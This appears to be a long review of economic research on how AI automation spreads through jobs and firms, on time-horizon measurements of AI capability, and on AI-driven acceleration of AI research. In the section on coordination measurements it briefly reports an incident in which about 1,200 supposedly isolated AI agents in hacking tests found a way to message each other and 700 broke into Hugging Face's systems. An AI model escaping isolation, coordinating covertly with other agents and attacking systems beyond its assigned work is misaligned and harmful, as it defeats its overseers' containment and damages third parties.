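In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study jobs in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the whole. Economists call this O-ring production, after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A worker divides a fixed number of hours among the tasks, and spending more time on a task improves its quality. When a machine takes over a task at a given quality, the worker has more time for the rest, which Gans and Goldfarb call the "focus" mechanism.

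The formulas in Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* can be applied to a small example. Suppose a job has three tasks, the worker has three hours, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the three qualities. By hand, output is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If a machine does one task at quality *m*, the worker can spend an hour and a half on each of the other two, and output is *m* × 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25*m*. Leaving aside the machine's cost, the firm gains if *m* is above about 0.44, so the machine can be less than half as good as the worker was at that task. If machines do two tasks, the worker spends all three hours on the last one and output is 3*m*², which is better than automating one task if *m* is above 0.75.

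The low thresholds depend on the assumption that a third hour on a task improves it as much as the first. If quality instead grew with the square root of the hours, the thresholds would be 0.67 and 0.87.

So far, the firm automates one task and later another. If it must also pay rent for each machine, measured in units of the job's original output, the order can change.

| Rent per machine | Quality at which one machine pays | Quality at which a second pays |
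|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 1.29 (only with the second) | 1.29 |

At a rent of 2 per machine, one machine of quality 1.3 adds 1.93 to output, which doesn't cover its cost. Two machines add 4.07 and cost 4. The second machine adds more than the first because it multiplies a better product, so the firm goes straight from no machines to two. In this example, the firm makes that jump whenever the rent is above about 1.76, because expensive machines have to be very good before they cover their cost. At lower rents, it adds machines one at a time. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, likewise warns that adoption "can be lumpy", with firms buying a package of tools.

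As in Jones and Tonetti's model, the firm gains nothing on the day it switches. Output rises from 1 to 5, but the rent on the two machines uses up the whole increase. The number of machines and the output change suddenly, while the firm's profit only begins to grow faster.

Automating the last task in a job saves the worker's whole wage. Imas compares two firms that could each spend $10 million to automate a task. One would then need no people, while the other would still need them for 19 other tasks. The first firm has a much stronger reason to spend the money. Suppose instead that two tasks remain, and that automating either one alone would save $5 million, while automating both would save $25 million in wages. The firm would automate neither until the cost per task fell to $12.5 million, and then it would automate both.

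A reader of Imas's essay concluded that workers in such jobs become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value. The three-task example shows why the loss may come late. At a machine quality of 2, a worker concentrating on the last task helps produce 12 units, while machines alone would produce 8. Ignoring rent, the firm would replace the worker only if the wage exceeded 4 units. But a worker who adds that much may be able to ask for a wage that high.

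### One check for several steps

Firms may also automate tasks together to reduce the checking people have to do. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that can do several consecutive steps while a person checks only the final result. For example, a data scientist might review only the finished report after the AI has fetched the data, run the analysis and written the draft.

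Suppose three steps take a person an hour each, and checking the AI's work takes 1.2 hours however many steps it has done. If the result is wrong, the AI tries again and the person checks again. Using AI for only one step saves no time, even if the AI is perfect, because the check takes longer than the work. But if the AI does all three steps, each with success rate *p*, the person makes 1/*p*³ checks on average, and the firm saves time once *p* is above 74%. Using AI for only two steps would save time only above 77%. As *p* rises, the firm therefore switches from using no AI to using it for all three steps at once. At 90%, the person spends an average of 1.65 hours instead of three, and at 99%, 1.24 hours.

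Demirer and colleagues find signs of this in data on how people use Anthropic's Claude. The steps that AI does tend to be next to each other. AI does fewer of the steps suited to it in occupations where those steps are scattered through the day, and it is more likely to do a given step in an occupation where it also does the neighbouring ones. A GPT model supplied the order of the steps, which adds some noise. The findings support the idea that one check covers several steps, but they come from comparing occupations, so they can't show whether firms made the change suddenly.

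Firms can also move tasks from one job to another. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that when technology improves smoothly, the content of jobs mostly shifts gradually. The shift is abrupt when the number of separate jobs changes, or when standard interfaces make work easier to pass on.

### Paying for the last part of a task

A firm can split a task between AI and people. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that chooses how accurate an AI to pay for and has people do the rest. The paper bases the AI's cost on scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve regularly, but by diminishing amounts, as developers add data, computing power and size. A nearly perfect system can therefore cost many times more than a fairly good one, which may be cheap.

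As a simplified example, suppose a system that handles 90% of cases costs $100,000, and each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) multiplies the cost by ten. Doing the work by hand costs $1 million, and the AI saves labour in proportion to the cases it handles.

| Share of cases AI handles | Cost of AI | Remaining labour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 50% | $20,000 | $500,000 | $520,000 |
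| 90% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 99% | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | $1,010,000 |

The firm does best at 90%. Going on to 99% would cost more than using no AI at all. A firm with a labour bill below $40,000 would not buy any system, since even the best choice would cost more than it saved.

If the price of accuracy fell fourfold every year, the firm would begin by automating half of the work, when doing so just broke even. A year later, AI would do three-quarters of the work and total costs would have fallen by half. After another year, it would do seven-eighths and costs would have fallen by three-quarters in total. Most of the value comes early because the last cases are worth no more than the first, whereas in O-ring production and economies held back by weak links, the last tasks are worth the most.

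Li and colleagues applied their full model to computer vision, covering 420 tasks in 263 American occupations. They surveyed 3,778 experts, partly to learn how accurate the work has to be. Firms acting alone would find it worth automating tasks that account for about 11% of the pay for such work, though most of this automation would be partial. They conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, and that many firms will have no reason to move beyond it.

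That conclusion is weaker for AI that many firms share. If a hundred firms like the one in the table bought from the same supplier, the 99% system would cost each firm $10,000, and each firm's total costs would fall to $20,000. Li and colleagues also find in their data that wider deployment pushes firms towards better systems and fuller automation. The developers of general models like Claude and GPT already spread their costs over enormous numbers of users. The biologist's laboratory in Patel's example would need a model trained on its own slides, so it is much closer to the firm that buys nothing.

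The savings also depend on people knowing which cases the AI has left unresolved, since otherwise somebody has to check them all.

Even if a firm or an economy eventually automates everything, the last tasks may take a long time to automate. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model AI that improves by collecting data as people use it. In cases where their model economy automates everything in the long run, the share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power law. For example, if that share were inversely proportional to the number of years elapsed, it would halve between years 10 and 20, then take another 20 years to halve again. Output growth can still become explosive in their model even if the last tasks are automated slowly.

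### Ninety years to automate one task

In these models, a firm changes its arrangements as soon as different ones become cheaper. AT&T, the largest American company for most of the twentieth century, took much longer to replace the operators who connected its calls by hand. By the 1920s, they made up more than half of its workforce. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) traces how mechanical switching replaced them. The technology dates from 1889, but AT&T did not install its first dial telephones until 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia, and it completed the change in 1978, on California's Santa Catalina Island.

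AT&T had plenty of capital, knew the technology well and made its own equipment, though it had built its whole business, including its prices, billing, accounting and customer relations, around telephone operators. It was testing automatic switches in the 1900s, but it had to adapt both the switches and the business before the two worked together.

That explains the wait before 1919 better than the 59 years after it. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute much of the later delay to the size of local markets. A hundred telephones have 4,950 possible connections, and a hundred thousand have about five billion, so connecting calls by hand became much harder as a city grew. Machines therefore brought large gains in big cities but very little in small towns. AT&T converted smaller places as the technology improved or their populations grew.

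On Santa Catalina, dial service replaced the local operators all at once, at midnight. The national change was slow because thousands of places switched at different times.

AT&T is a good precedent for AI that has to replace a task at the centre of a business, but a weaker one for AI that fits into existing work. Feigenbaum and Gross, drawing on earlier research, distinguish "point solutions", such as software that detects fraudulent payments, from "system solutions", which require firms to change how they work. Hybrid seed corn spread quickly because farmers could plant it without changing much else. The personal agents that reached many companies within weeks look like point solutions too. Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker would be a point solution for an entire job, which is why he expects firms to adopt it so fast.

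Unlike most firms, AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, so it could take decades to reorganise without losing its customers to a company designed around automatic switching.

### When new firms replace old ones

Borders, an American chain of bookshops, automated its stock control and invoices and put its catalogue online, but Amazon still drove it out of business. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) uses the two companies to illustrate how people and machines start to compete once machines can do every part of a task. Until then, better machines make the people who do the remaining essential parts more valuable. Amazon is an imperfect example of full automation because it employs many people in its warehouses, but Borders shows that a firm can adopt technology step by step and still fail.

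In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), Imas, Koh and Legg, economists and AI researchers at Google DeepMind, model this kind of competition between firms. They distinguish competence, which is skill at tasks, from coordination, which is the ability to work with others. Competence raises output per worker in firms of every size, while coordination determines how output per worker changes as a firm grows.

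Their example has six coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers with those scores reversed. Two coordinators score 1 at both tasks, but have a coordination score of 0.97, against 0.75 for everyone else. If a firm's members average *a* at coding and *b* at writing, its competence is 2/(1/*a* + 1/*b*), which is low if either average is low. A coder or writer working alone has a competence of 1.8, while a firm with equal numbers of each has a competence of 5.

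In a firm with *m* members and average coordination *y*, output per member is

competence × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*y* − 1).

The second factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which soon levels off. When *y* is below 1, the third is a loss from coordination, which keeps growing as the firm grows. Output per member therefore peaks at 1.75/(1 − *y*) − 1 members, which is 6 members when *y* is 0.75, 34 when it is 0.95 and 174 when it is 0.99. When *y* is 1 or more, a larger firm always produces more per member.

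Without AI, the twelve specialists do best in two mixed firms of six, where each produces 13.8 units, compared with 5.0 in a firm of six coders. The coordinators, who are the worst at both tasks, raise the best firm size to seven and earn almost ten times what they could get outside these firms. Imas and colleagues then add an AI that firms can copy without limit, at a cost of 1 per copy.

| AI available | Best size of an AI-only firm | Specialist's wage | Coordinator's wage |
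|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| Equal to the average person working alone | About 7 copies | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| Better than everyone at both tasks, coordination unchanged | About 7 copies | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The average AI puts none of the fourteen out of work, but it lowers their wages by making their output cheaper. An AI that scored 3 at both tasks would outperform each of these people working alone, yet it would still be less competent than a mixed team. This is because coders and writers make up for each other's weaknesses, which copies of one model can't do because they all have the same ones. A test that compares AI with individual people can therefore greatly overstate how ready it is to replace a firm.

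Better task skills cut specialists' wages by about 90%, but AI firms stay small. If instead the AI's coordination rises above 1, a single giant AI firm takes over any large enough market. Imas and colleagues say regulation, rival AI suppliers and capacity limits would probably prevent this takeover, and they do not offer it as a forecast.

The paper's Proposition 5 gives the conditions that determine whether people lose work gradually or suddenly in a market with one type of worker. The paper plots the most that a firm can produce per member, at the best size for each mix of people and AI, against the human share.

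If the curve bulges upwards (is strictly concave), as it does when people and AI have different strengths, mixing them works better than keeping them apart. Firms then reduce their human share continuously as AI improves, provided that each mix has a single best firm size and firms can reach it. The last people leave when an AI-only firm would gain no more per dollar from hiring a person, at the wage they could earn elsewhere, than from adding another copy of the AI.

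If the curve sags (is strictly convex), mixed firms do worse than firms that employ only people or only AI, so the two unmixed kinds compete on cost. The curve can sag when either people or AI are better at both the tasks and coordination, because each increase in their share then helps twice. Suppose a copy of the AI costs 1, people can earn 1 elsewhere, and an all-human firm produces 10 units per worker. When an AI-only firm produces 8 units per copy, competition sets the human wage at 10/8, or 1.25. At 9 units the wage is 1.11. Everyone still has a job until the AI reaches 10 units, when all the human firms close. This result holds only if AI-only firms are already in the market and both kinds of firm can reach their best size.

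Imas and colleagues show both gradual and sudden adoption in the coder and writer economy, after raising the outside wage to 1. When AI's coordination stays at 0.96 and its task skills rise from 3 to 3.4, a mixed firm gradually reduces its specialists from 4.58, reaching zero when the skills are at about 3.3. If the skills instead stay at 4 and coordination rises from 0.80, specialist employment drops straight from 12 to zero when coordination reaches about 0.85.

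"Gradual" here describes the response to AI's ability, and that ability may change fast. In the first case, a 10% rise in skill removes every specialist, and a single new model might bring that rise. The curve can also change shape as AI improves, with firms replacing people slowly at first and then closing in large numbers.

### Measurements that could tell the models apart

Total employment is a poor warning sign because, in the sudden case of Proposition 5, it stays full until the human firms close, although wages fall beforehand. If employment held steady while the gap shrank between what people earn in a trade and what they could earn elsewhere, that would suggest human firms are approaching the point where AI firms undercut them.

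Imas and colleagues want statistics on how much firms spend on payroll and on AI, which could show which kind of displacement is under way. If established firms steadily move money from payroll to AI, people are losing work inside firms that use both. If those firms change little while newcomers with hardly any staff take their customers, sudden displacement is more likely. Imas and colleagues cite a finding that start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than others founded at the same time. They also interpret the fall in work on freelance platforms as AI replacing people who work alone. But the remaining jobs were more complex, which would also happen if AI were gradually taking over the simpler ones.

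They also propose measuring how output grows with the number of identical AI copies when each has the same computing power. In early experiments they cite, output was proportional to the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. At that rate, doubling the agents multiplies output by only 1.4 to 1.6, while a giant AI firm would need output to more than double. These figures leave out the value of finishing sooner, which is a main reason to use many agents. Human firms could also fail well before AI reaches that threshold, as they did in the example at a coordination score of 0.85.

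An incident in July 2026 makes it harder to judge how well AI agents currently coordinate. During tests of their hacking abilities, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues count this as a breakdown of coordination because the agents were not doing their assigned work. But it is also evidence that hundreds of agents can organise themselves around a shared aim.

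The best evidence from inside a firm would be records of how people spend their time before and after AI takes over a task. Gans recommends collecting these, along with measures of the quality of the remaining work. If the focus mechanism is strong, we should see people spending more time on the tasks they keep and doing them better, and firms often buying several tools together. If the cost of accuracy matters more, we should see people and AI continue to share the same tasks, with the human share shrinking whenever accuracy gets cheaper.

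## Whether AI capability rises evenly or in sudden waves

Researchers who model AI adoption usually assume that AI improves smoothly. Two research groups have tested this assumption by giving AI models tasks of many lengths, and they got conflicting results.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026), a paper from MIT FutureTech, describes two ways AI could advance through a range of work. In a rising tide, AI gets somewhat better at a great many tasks at once. In a crashing wave, it quickly goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow set of tasks, while its performance on the rest hardly changes. The paper concludes that AI mostly advances like a tide, but METR's measurements of time horizons look more like a series of waves.

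### Reading the slope

Both groups fit the same kind of curve to their results. If *T* is the time a task takes a person and *p* is the AI's success rate,

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α + β log₁₀ *T*.

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 at a success rate of 50%, about 1.4 at 80% and about 3.9 at 98%. Better models have a higher α. The slope, β, is the change in log-odds each time a task gets ten times longer. The table shows what three slopes mean for an AI that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks.

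| Slope (β) | 6 minutes | 1 hour | 10 hours | 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.27 | 57% | 50% | 43% | 37% |
| −1.08 | 75% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| −2 | 88% | 50% | 12% | 2% |

If a new model's time horizon is ten times as long, every figure moves one column to the right. On ten-hour tasks, success rises from 12% to 50% if the slope is −2, but only from 43% to 50% if it is −0.27. The steep curve produces a wave because most of the improvement comes on tasks near the AI's limit. On the flat curve, success rises by about the same small amount on tasks of every length.

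### Sixty thousand ratings by workers

Mertens and colleagues took their tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to pick out the tasks that a language model might shorten by at least 10%, which left 11,768 of 18,786. They then used GPT-5 to write realistic examples of about 150 words, each containing all the information needed to do the task. They gave each example to five of 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, with instructions to answer in no more than 700 words.

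People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A 7 meant that a manager would accept the work without edits, an 8 that it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better. By July 2026 the survey had 60,845 usable ratings, covering 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks.

Across all models, 60% of answers were usable without edits. About 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. The fitted curve of success rate against task length had a slope of −0.27, so making a task ten times longer lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. The curve gives 63% success on one-hour tasks and 53% on tasks that take a 40-hour week.

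The slope is flat across most kinds of work. In about half of the occupational groups, it was indistinguishable from zero, and the steepest slope was −0.39, in personal care. Success rates ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the survey covered only the tasks that involve text.

Newer models were better at tasks of all lengths. The curve for leading models from 2025 is above the one for 2023 and 2024 models and almost parallel to it. But larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may require extra training in how to combine their parts, which size alone does not provide.

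Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% to 70%. If that pace continues, by 2030 they will produce usable answers to most of the tasks 88–97% of the time, and will beat an average worker's answers 78–91% of the time. Near-perfect success at an average worker's standard might take until 2035.

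Mertens and colleagues consider this forecast an upper bound, because computing power may not keep growing as fast. But it extrapolates more than four years from five quarters of data. The newest model in the survey dates from August 2025, so the survey could not show whether progress sped up in 2026.

### METR's steeper curve

METR times skilled people as they do a task, gives the same task to AI models, and has a program score the results. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), models almost always succeeded at the shortest tasks, and the time a task took people strongly predicted whether a model could do it. Mertens and colleagues used METR's data to re-estimate how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as their own.

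The curve for a single model is probably even steeper. In METR's original paper, making a task four to six times shorter raised success from 50% to 80%, a change of 1.4 in log-odds, which gives a slope of about −2. The −1.08 figure presumably pools results from many models, and mixing strong and weak models flattens the curve.

Time horizons have also grown faster in recent years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, estimated that they had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. With an older set of tasks, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024, so the estimate depends somewhat on which tasks METR includes. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long the others would take.

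Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks for METR's November 2026 update. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that leading models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold each year.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results allowing for errors in the measured times people took to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. One untested possibility is that METR recruited stronger engineers for the harder tasks,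 which could make the doubling time wrong too.

### When a longer horizon is a small step

METR's usual method assumes that a task becomes harder for AI by the same amount each time its length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with length. They fitted their curves to some of METR's tasks and tested them on others. The curves predicted results better than a straight line did on all twelve measures, mostly because they were more accurate for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

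One analysis found that AI has about as much trouble with two-minute tasks as with thirty-minute ones. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same distance. Many GPT-4-era models had horizons in the two-to-thirty-minute range, so some of their apparent progress came from how little difficulty varied among those tasks.

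Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and for the strongest models, their method and METR's give nearly the same results. But they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising steadily on tasks longer than those METR has now. If difficulty levels off again for tasks that take between a week and three months, for example, one modest improvement could make many projects of that length possible at about the same time.

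### Why the two curves differ

Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap between the MIT survey's slope of −0.27 and METR's slope of −1.08. METR's set includes tasks that take only seconds, but leaving out the shortest ones changes its slope only to −0.99. Pooling the models doesn't explain the gap either, since the curves for individual models in the MIT survey are also mostly flat.

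Workers may have misjudged how long tasks take, and random errors of this kind flatten a curve. But to explain the whole gap, the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5, such as estimating that a three-hour task takes about half an hour or more than sixteen hours. Mertens and colleagues consider errors that large implausible.

Rating errors could also flatten the curve. Suppose raters accept 30% of bad answers and reject 20% of good ones. A true fall in the success rate from 90% to 10% would then look like a fall from 75% to 35%. Mertens and colleagues think noise in the ratings has little effect on their estimates, but the raters did not have to use the answers they approved. Epoch AI, by contrast, graded newer models on work it needed itself, and no model met the standard it sets for employees.

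Mertens and colleagues favour an explanation based on the type of task. METR's tasks, such as finding a bug, have definite answers, while much office work is open-ended. Subject matter can't be the whole explanation, because the slope for computing and mathematical occupations in their survey is −0.29, close to the average.

The format of the tasks probably matters more. An AI in METR's tests has to work through a long task step by step, using files and software, and an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. In the MIT survey, a model received all the information in one prompt and wrote one answer. Mertens and colleagues show that their slope can be interpreted as measuring how quickly the number of dependent steps grows with a task's length. If a twenty-hour task and a one-hour task both end in a few hundred words, the AI may have to get hardly any more steps right in the longer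 one.

They argue that the word limit should have lowered scores most on long tasks, and so made the curve steeper. This would be true if raters marked answers down for leaving things out. But if raters accepted a good summary of what twenty hours of work would produce, the limit made long tasks easier. Most answers were well under 700 words, which is consistent with both explanations.

The MIT results are therefore a better guide to short written work in which someone has already gathered the facts, and METR's to long projects that an AI carries out by itself. Even METR's results may overstate how well AI does on projects inside companies. According to Faisal, the 80% horizons on real work in Naam's comparison were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. These are much closer to the result of the MIT survey, in which the best models of 2025 reached 80% success only on tasks of up to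 about five minutes.

### How fast each task becomes reliable

Time horizons in the MIT survey double every 2.7 months, even faster than in METR's tests. But when the curve of success rate against task length is nearly flat, a tiny rise in success lengthens the horizon enormously, so Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the success rate. The table applies each group's slope and doubling time to a task at which AI now succeeds half the time.

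| | MIT survey | METR, slope −1.08 | METR, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in horizon per year | 22-fold | 10-fold | 10-fold |
| Success after one year | 59% | 75% | 88% |
| Years from 50% to 98% success | 11 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Years by which 100-hour tasks trail 6-minute tasks | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

On METR's tasks, AI takes two to four years to go from unreliable to reliable, and it reaches short tasks about three years before long ones. In the MIT survey, the same change takes about eleven years for each task, but AI reaches long tasks only about two years after short ones. At that pace, the easiest and hardest occupational groups are also about two years apart.

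A rising tide can therefore delay value and then deliver much of it within a few years. Suppose an office can't check AI's work, so it delegates a type of task only once AI succeeds at it 98% of the time. On the flat curve, the office would gain nothing for a long time, and then short and long tasks in most occupations would pass 98% fairly close together. On the steep curve, it could start delegating short tasks sooner and add longer ones later.

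The change would still not be sudden. In the earlier delegation example with $80 checks, nearly all the value came as success rose from 91% to 99%, and at the MIT pace AI would take about six years to get from 91% to 99%. These dates depend on the upper end of the fitted curve, and Mertens and colleagues warn that a different formula could give quite different results there.

### Smooth averages and sudden changes

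A smooth average can hide sudden changes in individual tasks. If AI masters a tenth of an occupation's tasks each year, as in the earlier example of the hundred-task firm, average success rises steadily, but a worker who spends all day on one of those tasks sees a sudden change. If the order in which AI masters the tasks is unrelated to how long they take, the curve of success rate against task length stays flat as it rises each year.

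Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to go from performing poorly to outperforming workers on a narrow set of tasks within a year. Their data support this for broad groups of tasks, but less strongly for single tasks, because only five models attempted each example. In METR's repeated tests, GPT-5 always succeeded at some tasks near its time horizon and always failed at others, which suggests that abrupt changes in performance on individual tasks may be common.

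An older dispute, over "emergent abilities", also depended on how researchers measured progress. In 2022 two groups of researchers argued that language models abruptly gain some abilities as they grow, while smaller models show little sign of them. According to Mertens and colleagues, others replied in 2023 that some of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit number and gives credit only if every digit is right. As accuracy on each digit rises from 80% to 95% and then 99%, the score rises from 11% to 60% and then 90%. The model has improved steadily, but someone who needs the whole number for a bank transfer gets most of the benefit in one step.

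### Work that calls for judgment

METR's November update also included tasks whose answers a program could not check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

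The models have still improved at designing tests. Faisal reports that METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had since reached "borderline above the bar". This improvement helped METR's researchers little while no design was good enough to use, but another of the same size might give them several usable designs.

METR had only a few such tasks, so it can't tell how fast AI is improving at judgment in general. In the MIT survey, workers accepted 56% of the answers to management tasks and 62% of the answers to community and social service tasks, which suggests that open-ended work isn't always hard for AI. METR's tasks were closer to original research, where a competent but ordinary answer is of little use.

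### Work that a computer can check

Computers can check mathematical proofs more easily than the results of most other work. A mathematician or an AI can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, so nobody has to read the whole proof to know that it is correct. People still have to check that the statement in Lean matches the original conjecture, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

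Checking answers quickly helps developers train better models, because in reinforcement learning a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily verify an answer. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on other kinds of work.

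Automatic proof checking also lets people use a model that nearly always fails, because nobody has to read thousands of wrong proofs to find a correct one. Suppose each attempt at a conjecture has one chance in 100,000 of producing a correct proof. In 3,000 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is about 3%. If the odds improve to one in 1,000 per attempt, that chance rises to 95%. A test that measured success on a single attempt would record only a rise from 0.001% to 0.1%, which hardly anyone would notice. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which is not fully true in practice, and some proofs may be beyond a model however often it tries.

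Several other features of mathematics can make its progress abrupt. A proof with one gap leaves the conjecture open, so partial success counts for much less than it does in most office work. A theorem needs proving only once, and people can use it without reorganising a company. Mathematicians also keep long lists of unsolved problems, so a single improvement in AI could settle many of them at about the same time.

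Programming comes closest to sharing these advantages, but automatic tests catch only the mistakes that programmers thought to test for, whereas Lean checks every step of a proof. For most of the tasks in the MIT survey, an experienced worker had to judge whether each answer was good enough. If someone found a cheap and reliable way to check answers for one of those tasks, AI might improve at it much faster than the survey's trend implies.

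## Whether AI that does AI research turns gradual progress into a jump

Much of AI research is programming, which a computer can check easily, so AI may quickly get better at improving AI. Each better system would then shorten the wait for the next, and gradual progress could become very fast without any single large discovery.

### The loop and its condition

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this research feedback loop into three stages:

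1. Better AI adds to the labour available for AI research, because it can write code, run experiments and eventually propose ideas.
2. More labour adds to the total research effort, although researchers also need computers to test their ideas.
3. More research effort produces better AI, and the loop starts again.

The loop can speed up or fade. In the simplest case, AI does all the research, the number of computers stays fixed, and doubling software quality (the ability developers get from a given amount of computing power) doubles the amount of research done. Each doubling takes more work than the last because researchers find the easy ideas first. The loop speeds up only if the supply of research labour grows faster than the work required.

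Let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles once. Each doubling of software quality then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | About 510 years |
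| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months | About 20 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. If *r* is 2, that takes less than two years, even though quality rises smoothly throughout.

Past growth rates give a rough estimate of *r*. If research effort doubled every two years while software quality doubled every year, *r* would be 2. Forethought made this comparison, measuring effort by the number of human researchers, and concluded that *r* is probably above 1. If so, the first AI able to fully automate AI development might produce far more advanced systems within months, without any more computers.

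Forethought names the fixed amount of computing power as one of two major obstacles. Companies bought many more computers for experiments in the years when software was improving, so the comparison probably credits researchers with some progress that came from extra computers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which software progress is proportional to

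labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

Doubling labour alone then speeds up research by only 46%. With a fixed number of computers, the loop accelerates only if *r* is above about 1.8. If *r* is 2, ten doublings take more than four years instead of 20 months. So whether AI research produces an explosion or fairly steady progress can depend on quantities that nobody has measured well.

### Smooth and fast in Davidson's model

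Davidson included this loop in the 2023 model behind Open Philanthropy's report. The model's median estimate is that takeoff, from AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks by value to AI able to do all of them, lasts three years. This requires effective compute to grow 10,000-fold, or about 22-fold a year. Davidson thought growth would probably exceed fivefold a year and could reach a hundredfold, as companies spent more on training and chips and algorithms improved.

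AI's contribution to AI research starts small in this model. Davidson guessed that by the time AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks, it would speed up AI research by 1.3 to 1.8 times. The effect grows as AI takes over more of the research. In his simulations, it shortened the time AI took to go from 20% to 100% of tasks by a factor of about 2.5, so a three-year takeoff would last seven or eight years without it. He gave about a 25% chance that going from 20% to 100% would take less than a year and a 20% chance that it would take more than ten.

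Later models focus more on what happens inside AI companies. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, originally used METR's time horizons to estimate when developers would build an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The group's later forecasts also depend on research taste, the skill of choosing what to try next. Forethought's analysis leaves out hardware growth to show what software improvements could do alone. In these models, the fastest progress can begin once AI is good at AI research, even if it does little work elsewhere in the economy.

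### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about the loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment and that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent over eleven weeks on the assessment. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that METR did not try the unreleased models itself or ask to.

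METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Progress in the earlier period was already fast, because it included the first reasoning models, which Epoch AI associates with a previous acceleration.

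The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis, and is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Allowing for uncertainty beyond the benchmark data, METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

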